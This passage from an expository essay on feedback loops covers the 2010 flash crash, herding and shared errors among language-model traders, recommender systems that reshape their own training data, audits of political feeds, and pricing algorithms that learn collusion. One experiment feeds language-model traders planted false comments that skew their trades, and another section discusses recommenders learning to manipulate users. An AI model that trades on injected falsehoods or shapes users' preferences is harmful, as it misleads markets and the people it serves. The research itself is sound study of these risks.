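Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the large seller's own trades and argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. Normally, when selling pushes the E-mini below SPY, arbitrageurs buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, which spreads the selling across the whole stock market. If they stop, all the selling stays in the futures market, which may have been too small to absorb it. This would help explain why an order that was modest relative to the whole stock market could move prices so far.

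David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured order-flow toxicity in the hours before the crash. Toxicity is roughly the risk that the people who accept a dealer's offers know something the dealer doesn't, and their measure of it depends on the imbalance between buying and selling. It was abnormally high well before 2:32, so dealers already had a reason to withdraw. On this account, the market was fragile before the large order arrived, and something else might have set off a crash.

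Accounts differ even on what kinds of orders the seller used. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for others to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the orders were posted offers and half were market orders, which execute immediately. A program that relied partly on posted offers would have had trouble keeping up with its target when buyers were scarce, which fits the shortfall before the pause.

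Almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them away whenever the price came close. Traders and trading programs that took the waiting sell orders as a sign of a coming fall would lower their prices, and he could profit from the movement. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

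His guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. On May 6 his program ran for more than two hours and then stopped at about 2:40, several minutes before the worst of the fall. He had used similar methods on other days without any crash. His orders may well have added to the pressure on an already weak market, but it is hard to say how much. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used can't settle the question either, because they leave out orders that nobody accepted.

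Sarao chose his actions by predicting how other traders, including automated ones, would respond, while the programs he deceived had no model of him. Fixed behavior helps engineers, but it is just as helpful to someone who wants to exploit a machine. People seldom study a bridge's resonant frequency to exploit it for profit.

These explanations are largely compatible. The large order explains the timing best, toxic order flow could explain the dealers' reluctance, and broken arbitrage could explain the lack of support from other markets. Spoofing could have added to any of these. The pause is the best evidence that a lack of buyers was central to the crash. Nothing about the program or the economy changed in those five seconds, but traders had time to enter new orders before anyone could trade against them, and the E-mini stopped falling.

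### Two later crashes

The crash looked like a freak event until the morning of October 15, 2014, when the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within about 12 minutes. In a summary on LSE's business blog, Kirilenko and colleagues write that this "flash rally" reopened the discussion about how vulnerable automated markets are. Regulators found no single cause and no large order like the one in 2010, which suggests that prices can swing this way without one.

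In early trading in Asia on October 7, 2016, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar and quickly regained much of the loss. An automatic halt seems to have made the crash worse. Trading in sterling futures stopped in Chicago, and some banks and trading firms that used the futures price as a guide withdrew from the currency market, which stayed open. A similar pause brought buyers back in 2010, but this one drove some away because it halted only one of two connected markets.

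### Do language-model traders move together?

The fall in 2010 ended when enough people disagreed with the sellers. Fewer people may disagree with sellers if many investors take their advice from the same few language models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions.

Traders can move together by copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating an experiment that other economists had run on 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees all the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or pass. The price starts at 50 and moves with each trade.

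In the simplest version everyone has a hint, so a first purchase raises the price to 70. If the next trader's hint is bad, it cancels out the good hint that the purchase revealed, so she values the asset at 50 and should sell. Following the crowd is never profitable in this version, because the price already reflects what the crowd knew.

In another version, the price moves as if there were an 85 percent chance that nothing has happened and nobody has a hint, so after two purchases it has reached only about 58. A trader with a hint knows that something has happened and that the others probably had hints too. Even if her hint is bad, she should value the asset at about 69 and buy. Herding is then the profitable choice, but it hides her information from later traders.

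Hansen and Lee ran the experiment with four language models. The models followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They traded the same way whatever their hints were in at most 9 percent of decisions, usually against the crowd, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. Telling the models when herding would pay made them herd more, but they still tended to avoid it.

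This is reassuring about copying, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. But traders can also move together without copying each other, and the experiment gave each trader a separate hint, while real investors mostly read the same news. The hints were normally labeled white or blue. In one variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, and the models made very few rational decisions. They didn't need to watch each other to make this mistake, and presumably shared it because they had learned from similar text.

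Ross, So and colleagues (2026) study shared mistakes in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, and measured how closely the remainders agreed. Models that scored higher on two general benchmarks agreed more, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

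Agreement of this kind limits what a crowd can do. If N traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.002, whereas ten of these models reduce it to about 0.011, and ten thousand would barely lower it further.

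Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market with one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models received an accurate signal of the value, prices followed it more closely as the proportion of traders that were language models rose. They then added eight comments to every model's input in every round, each claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market whose traders bought and sold at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, chose the right direction least often, only 42 percent of the time.

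The size of that effect depends a lot on the experiment's design. The comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate, every model saw the same comments, and each run used a single family of models. The experiment shows what happens if everyone sees and believes a falsehood, but not how often that would happen. It is still useful, because agreement among traders steadies prices when what they agree on is true, and a test with accurate signals would find only that benefit.

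Kohli asks whether such agreement would produce a crash, using a simulation of AI agents that manage money for large numbers of clients. The agents in it follow rules and are not language models themselves, but Kohli set the correlation of their opinions partly from the results of Ross and colleagues. With a single provider handling about 80 percent of chatbot use, and 40 percent of the variation in opinions coming from each client's own circumstances, the effective number of independent investors is

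1 / [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] = 2.0

Here 0.48 is the share of the models' variation that is common to all providers, and 0.66 measures how concentrated the providers are. With these values, millions of clients would have about as much diversity of opinion as two people. Splitting the clients evenly among a great many providers would raise that only to the equivalent of 3.5 people.

In the simulation, the agents' shared opinions did not make market-wide selling much worse. An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared opinions crowd investors into the same shares but don't make them leave the market. The large market-wide falls came from automatic risk rules, some of which sell when prices become volatile, while others halve a client's holdings after a 15 percent loss. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones barely changed the size of the worst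 falls. Varying the risk rules' settings between clients reduced it by about half, and combining this with slower selling and a cap on the agents' daily trading reduced it by 63 percent.

So the danger in Kohli's model comes from the part that most resembles the programs of 2010. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed a tenth of the market deepened a fall of about 40 percent by 8.6 percentage points. Yet even when they managed 15 percent of the market, ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent a year, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the danger.

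Kohli derives the same multiplier as the toy loop, 1/(1 − g), for selling that causes more selling. But the estimated gain, g, was small, reaching only 0.06 even in a deliberately harsh variant where every client had automatic risk rules. A gain of that size would add about 6 percent to a fall. Most of the damage seems to come from many accounts responding at once to the same outside shock, and only a little from their responding to their own sales. This result may not carry over to a flash crash, because the model moves one day at a time and so leaves out anything that begins and ends within an afternoon. The model also has no arbitrageurs and only 20 shares, and it can't yet be checked against real trading because agents of this kind don't manage enough money.

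The traders in these three studies have no information about anyone who might stop them, so the results are evidence about correlation and feedback but not about strategy toward operators. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones under the same conditions in a simulated market. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, with no results yet.

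## Recommender systems that change the data they learn from

A recommender system changes its surroundings more slowly than a trading program, which moves prices within seconds, and the change is harder to spot because it ends up in the training data. The system scores every available item, such as a new video, for each user and shows her the few with the highest scores. She watches some and ignores the rest. Engineers then train the next version on her responses, so it learns from behavior that the last version helped to produce. A video that the system never shows gets no views, so the next version has no evidence that anyone would like it.

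Critics of recommenders often merge three claims: that these systems narrow what people see, change what people do on the platform, and change what people believe or want. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, someone whose feed fills up with cycling may click on more cycling videos without becoming fonder of cycling.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

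In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues published a general theory of performative prediction, meaning prediction whose use changes the thing predicted. Suppose that a video site predicts a user will watch θ minutes of cooking videos a day, and that it shows her more of them the higher the prediction. Suppose also that she then watches μ + εθ minutes on average. Here μ is what she would watch without any promotion, and ε is the extra viewing for each predicted minute. When the site retrains on the result, its next prediction is

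θ(next) = μ + εθ

This is the equation for the microphone and loudspeaker, with ε as the loop gain. If μ is 10 and ε is 0.5, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, settling at 20, which is μ/(1−ε). If ε is 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing until she has no more time to watch.

Once the site has settled at 20, its predictions are right on average and the loop can't be detected from its records. We would see twenty minutes a day if μ were 20 and ε were 0, but also if μ were 10 and ε were 0.5, or if μ were 2 and ε were 0.9. An adaptive flight controller has the same problem when the pilot holds a steady course. To separate μ from ε, the site would have to deliberately change its recommendations for some users.

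The general theory covers any model and any kind of data. Let θ now stand for all of a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a piece of data z. Then

R(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ′)

is the loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ brings about. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if R(θ*, θ*) ≤ R(θ, θ*) for every θ. No other model does better on the data that θ* brings about, so retraining changes nothing. A model θ* is *performatively optimal* if R(θ*, θ*) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every θ, which compares each model on the data that it would bring about itself.

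Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data move. The loss must be bowl-shaped, and γ is its smallest curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the cooking example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the condition reduces to the earlier rule that ε must be below 1.

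Real recommenders may not meet the condition, because it requires the data to change smoothly as the model changes. A tiny change in two scores can swap the first and second videos on a list and change what thousands of people watch. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work assumed a smooth response, although sudden jumps are common in practice.

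The stable point in the cooking example is also optimal, but in general neither property implies the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst choice available. For example, suppose a music service sets the amount of jazz, θ, between −1 and 1, where 0 is the usual mix. Listeners grow fond of what they hear, so their average taste for extra jazz, z, is 0.8θ. The loss is θ²/2 − zθ, the penalty for departing from the usual mix minus the listeners' enjoyment.

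For listeners with taste z, the best choice is θ = z. Each retraining therefore cuts θ to 0.8 of its previous value, and θ approaches 0. But substituting 0.8θ for z gives a loss of −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. The service would do better to hold θ at 1, yet the best fit to each round's data would be a little less jazz than in the round before.

The optimal point also has a drawback, because the service reaches it by changing what its listeners like. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and another responds. Ordinary retraining does not account for the response. A training method that did would reward the system for changing people, which is one source of the claim that recommenders learn to manipulate users.

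### What the early simulations assumed

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) had simulated the loop before this theory appeared, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. At every step, each of 100 simulated users picked one item and ten new items arrived. The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by popularity, matching tags, what a user's friends had picked, or hidden patterns in who had picked what. They compared these with a random list and an ideal list based on each user's true tastes. In some runs the recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps. In others they trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90.

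Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. Two users with 50 items each and 25 in common would score 25/75, or one-third. When training happened only once, the scores rose slightly above those under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated training, all four recommenders made users more alike than their tastes justified. The gap widened with each round, but users didn't get correspondingly more out of their choices. Those who got the least out of their choices generally resembled their partners the most.

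The simulated users came to pick the same things even though their tastes never changed, so this result concerns only behavior. Position on the list was the main cause. The simulation multiplied an item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8, so the tenth item had to be more than six times as appealing as the first for a user to choose it. Chaney and colleagues found the same pattern with other formulas for rank, but in every run users had to pick something at each step and could not leave the site.

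In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate a single user whose interests change. Her interest in each item is a number μ, which can take any value, and she clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Her interest rises by a small amount δ if she clicks on an item she is shown and falls by δ if she ignores it. At μ = 1 she clicks 73 percent of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.46δ at each showing. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount, so repeated showings tend to strengthen both liking and dislike.

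They proved that interest in an item drifts without bound if the system keeps showing the item and two further conditions hold. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and once interest is far enough from zero, the average change must move it further away by at least some fixed amount. The unbounded drift affects behavior only in that the probability of a click approaches 1 or 0.

In the main simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the system chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interests drifted under all five recommenders tested. They drifted slowest when items were chosen at random and faster under two standard learning methods. Drift was faster still when the recommender had perfect information about the user's current interests, and fastest when it had information about how strongly each item would reinforce itself. Greater accuracy, which engineers normally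 count as an improvement, therefore made the drift worse. Adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect information about current interests also sped up the drift, because it turned up items that reinforced themselves more strongly. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grew at least in proportion to time.

Jiang and colleagues wrote that interest in every item would run off to infinity. Under their own rule, this is true only of items with a positive δ. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click made the user *less* interested, and her interest tended to return toward zero. The drift depends on the assumption that people come to like whatever they click on, which is true of some things and false of others. (Few people who have just bought a washing machine want another.)

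Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, used the same kind of user but gave her interest some probability of resetting to a new random value at each step. These resets stopped the drift, which random noise in her interests had not done. With an average step of 0.005, their formula limits expected interest to about 0.5 if it resets once in 100 steps, and to about 5 if it resets once in 1,000. At those levels, she would click 62 percent and 99 percent of the time. How much the loop matters therefore depends on how often people lose interest, which none of these studies measured.

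We need data from real platforms to learn whether real people change what they want, because Chaney and colleagues could not have found such a change and Jiang and colleagues were almost certain to find one.

### Do platforms narrow what people see?

In 2020, Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with outside academics on studies around the US presidential election. One of these, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), examined what all active adult users in the country saw. The median user got 50.4 percent of what she saw from friends, pages and groups that shared her political leaning, and 14.7 percent from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political content and news each made up about 7 percent of the median user's feed.

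These figures don't show whether the algorithm or the users narrowed the feed, because people choose their own friends and pages. One way to isolate the algorithm's effect is to compare its feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Posts from news organizations made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed and 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists made up 21.5 percent of the chronological feed and 27.3 percent of the algorithmic one.

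On this evidence, the algorithm narrowed users' feeds in some respects but not others. It raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, which made those feeds slightly more mixed. For Republicans and independents, that share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. Among activists' posts, however, the algorithm favored each user's own side.

Researchers can also audit a platform with automated accounts. They might give two accounts the same viewing history, then have one follow the recommendations while the other copies a real user's choices. Because the accounts otherwise match, any difference in what they see must come from the recommendations or the choices. Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm surrounds people with views like their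 own.

Audits of other platforms have found partisan skews. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks with accounts primed with Democratic or Republican videos. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found that the imbalance in partisan content differed systematically between the two kinds of account. In an older Twitter experiment, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, accounts with no political preference started by following different sources. Those that began with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that began with left-leaning sources drifted toward the center.

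*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used real volunteers. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified posts from far-left friends by an estimated 22 percent. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 43 percent.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 audit of YouTube by Haroon and colleagues for the claim that recommenders can lead to growing radicalization in society. An audit of this kind uses automated accounts, which have no opinions to change, so it is evidence only about what a platform shows. Even an audit that found increasingly extreme recommendations could not establish that they radicalize people.

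### Do people act or think differently?

The effect of feeds on what people do is much easier to show. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to a chronological feed during the 2020 election spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so a feed without an algorithm isn't a neutral or healthier baseline.

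Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For the treatment group, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed. These posts made up 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the control group. People in the treatment group engaged less with like-minded sources overall, but they were more likely to engage with each such post they saw.

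None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. These included belief in false claims and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Removing reshared posts also had none, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers.

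All three Meta experiments took something away from existing users. Gauthier and colleagues could also study the effect of adding something, because X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table gives the effects of switching, in standard deviations.

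| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

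Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who didn't switch. The change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the combined figure for views in the last column would be about −0.12 instead of +0.02. By a rough calculation from the published results, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and users who followed them would keep seeing their posts with the algorithm off. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched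 to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people had chosen their original feeds. Reweighting the sample to make the two groups similar in age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in a trait the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they read.

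If the explanation is right, years of algorithmic recommendations may already have shaped whom people followed on Facebook, and three months without the algorithm would not have reversed that. The null Meta results show that removing the algorithm did little during one election, but they don't rule out an earlier effect.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment on X that changed the content more selectively. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign with 1,256 participants. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and moved them up or down the feed without deleting any. Northeastern University reported that, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw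 fewer such posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler.

This need not conflict with the null result in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study. They reduced posts from like-minded sources, many of which had nothing to do with politics, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts from anyone. The effect may also have been too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-point change is 0.1 standard deviations, just inside the range their study could not exclude.

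Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, write that recommenders optimized for engagement produce polarization as a byproduct of their success. One work they cite, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading a chronological timeline. But that study measured feelings right after each post, and according to the paper, lasting effects are unclear. The evidence from X supports only the narrower conclusion that one platform's algorithm moved some people's views on current issues within seven weeks, without measurably changing their party affiliation or their dislike of the other party.

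### Why testing before launch is not enough

A company that wants to test a new recommender before launch usually starts by hiding some of its users' past clicks and checking how well the new system predicts them. But those clicks came from D(θ) for the old system, and the relevant data, from D(θ) for the new one, don't exist until people use it. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favor systems that resemble the old one. For example, the research website MovieLens recommends films by comparing users' past behavior. Other recommenders that work the same way therefore probably score too well on its public datasets, which many researchers use to compare designs.

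Arup could rely on its early tests of the Millennium Bridge because walkers kept pushing the same way after the repair. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar assumption when they measure progress on fixed tests, since a benchmark does not change in response to the system. They call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap.

A company could also simulate its users, but the results would depend on what its engineers assumed about people. Dean and colleagues observe that most simulators treat the supply of content as fixed, and so ignore how a recommender affects the people who make the videos. A small trial with real users can also mislead if it is short. In one of their illustrations, a viewer's watch time is the quality of the videos times her attention span, and each day her attention span becomes half its previous value plus the quality.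 If quality is 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then rises to 2, her watch time is 4 on the first day but eventually reaches 8, so a one-day trial would capture only the initial doubling and miss that watch time eventually quadruples.

A randomized holdout group deals with some of these problems. The company launches the new system but keeps a small random group of users on the old one, or on no recommender at all, for months or years. Because the group is random, any systematic difference between its members and everyone else must come from the system. In the cooking example, a holdout group that got no promotion would watch 10 minutes a day while everyone else watched 20. This would show that μ is 10 and ε is 0.5, which no amount of data from the main system could do. The comparison can be costly for the company, since people without the algorithm tend to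 use the platform less.

The holdout works this well only if each person's viewing depends on her own feed alone. Suppose instead that she also watches what her friends talk about, and that creators make more of whatever is popular. Her viewing might then be

10 + 0.2θ + 0.3Θ

where θ is the prediction for her and Θ is the average prediction for everyone. The site as a whole still settles at 20 minutes. A small holdout group has a θ of 0, but Θ is still 20 because everyone else keeps using the system, so its members watch 16 minutes. The company would measure an effect of 4 minutes, while switching the recommender off for everybody would eventually cut viewing by 10.

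Economists call such indirect influences general equilibrium effects, and *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds could not capture them. A ranking algorithm might make politics angrier by rewarding people who write angry posts, and users with chronological feeds would still see those posts. The participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment made up about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly users in the United States, too few to give anyone who posted for a large audience a reason to write differently.

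A holdout group also doesn't remove the recommender's earlier effects. Members who used the old recommender for years would still follow the accounts it led them to, as the users who switched off X's algorithm did. New users would avoid this problem, but they would still join a platform full of posts that other people wrote with the algorithm in mind. A company could randomize whole cities or countries instead of individuals to capture effects that spread among neighbors and friends, but creators with a worldwide audience would still be making videos for people everywhere else.

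## When trial-and-error learning looks strategic

A program with no model of other agents can still behave as if it had one. In computer simulations, two pricing programs that learn by trial and error often settle on high prices. When researchers force one to cut its price, the other cuts too, and after a few rounds both return to the old level. Human managers who did this would be punishing a rival for undercutting them. Economists have argued since 2020 about whether the programs are doing something similar, and critics of recommender systems raise the same kind of question about those that appear to shape their users.

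### One step of Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later profit counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry in its row, but sometimes picks one at random to gain experience. It then updates the entry it has just used and no other:

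new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount on the future.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs set prices for competing firms. Each program chose among 15 prices based on the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor was 0.95. Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93.

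By their demand formula, two firms that both charge 1.90 earn 0.337 each per round. Earning that forever is worth 0.337/0.05, or 6.74, so suppose that this is the entry for staying at 1.90. A firm that drops to 1.60 while its rival stays put earns 0.399. Suppose that the entry for this cut is 6.50, and that the best entry in the row it leads to is 6.20. After trying the cut, the program computes

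0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.399 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.47

The cut earned more than staying at 1.90 would have, but its entry fell because poor profits have tended to follow that situation. If the rival usually ignored cuts, the best entry in the next row might be 6.74, and the same step would raise the entry to 6.55. Enough repetitions would teach the program to undercut.

The pricing program uses the rival's price only as one of the two numbers that select a row in its table, and it could learn about the weather in the same way. As Calvano and colleagues put it, the method treats rivals' actions like any other state variable.

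### The pricing experiments of 2020

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. The effect was weaker but still substantial with three or four firms.

High prices alone would have been weak evidence of collusion. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms held back output, which raises prices. The firms held back even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, although such firms cannot punish rivals. They had probably just failed to learn which output was most profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore followed the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

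To look for such a scheme, the researchers waited until a pair of programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices back. The temporary gain from the cut was generally smaller than the loss that followed. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude by trial and error alone.

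### Punishment or stale estimates?

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm." The later journal version objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm's goals, and that the experiments require every competitor to use the same algorithm. A shop that changed its prices hourly would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. It could train the algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then face a rival it had never trained with.

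Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how high prices can arise without punishment, through a process they call spontaneous coupling. To see how this might work, suppose two programs with no memory each choose between a high and a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each program starts with an estimate of 2.5 for the high price and 3 for the low one.

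Both therefore charge the low price and earn 2. With a learning rate of 0.15, five rounds bring their estimates for the low price down to 2.44. Both then switch to the high price, earn 3, and raise their estimates for it toward 3. The estimate for the low price stays at 2.44 because neither program is charging it. An experimental cut earns 4 but lifts that estimate only to about 2.7, so the program soon goes back to the high price. It goes back because it rarely corrects a bad estimate, not because it expects retaliation, since it has no record of what the other program did.

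If the designer also told each program what the price it didn't charge would have earned, the program would soon learn that it earns more by cutting its price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that enough feedback of this kind removes the coupling. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also finds high prices across broad families of "reasonable" algorithms, without assuming that they play equilibrium strategies. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), prices stay fixed once the programs stop experimenting, so any remaining errors persist.

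The 2020 programs did have a memory, so we can't infer what they learned from spontaneous coupling. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market and froze their tables before testing them.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Force one program to cut its price | The other cut too in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old pattern |
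| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | The other cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Match each program with a stranger from another run | The excess over the competitive price shrank by 80 percent |
| Compute the most profitable departure against the frozen partner | It raised profit by 17.5 percent on average |

The first result reproduces the apparent punishment. But in 914 of the pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same pattern, so prices would have become high again after any disturbance.

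The response to a price increase is harder to interpret. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a real punishment rule could react to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. The existence of a profitable departure is better evidence against deterrence. A one-round cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original experiment, but a better-planned series of prices would have made money despite their partners' reactions. The programs kept prices high because they had not found that series.

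This doesn't make the high prices harmless, and a partner that was still learning might eventually have removed the gain. Calvano and colleagues have also defended their interpretation in later work, partly by arguing that collusion depends on how much weight the programs give to future profits, as it should if the deterrence is real. They had reported that about half of their original sessions reached an equilibrium along the path that play followed, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute. But the newer tests examine many more possible departures, so they are better evidence of whether the threat works.

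The rematching result also bears on additive safety, because the high prices depend on the particular pair of programs. An antitrust authority that tested each program against a fresh opponent would see mostly competitive prices, even though the original pair charged far more.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes mainly from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not observe which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, adoption raised average margins by about 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted and rose by 28 percent if both did.

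A station without competitors gained nothing from the software, which suggests that the gains elsewhere came from a change in competition and not simply from better estimates of demand. Margins began to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs or their owners were learning.

The German study cannot show what the pricing software learned. A hand-written rule that matches any price cut within minutes would also make cutting prices pointless, without any trial and error. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The German results are good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that it does so in the way the simulations describe.

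### Trading programs that hold back

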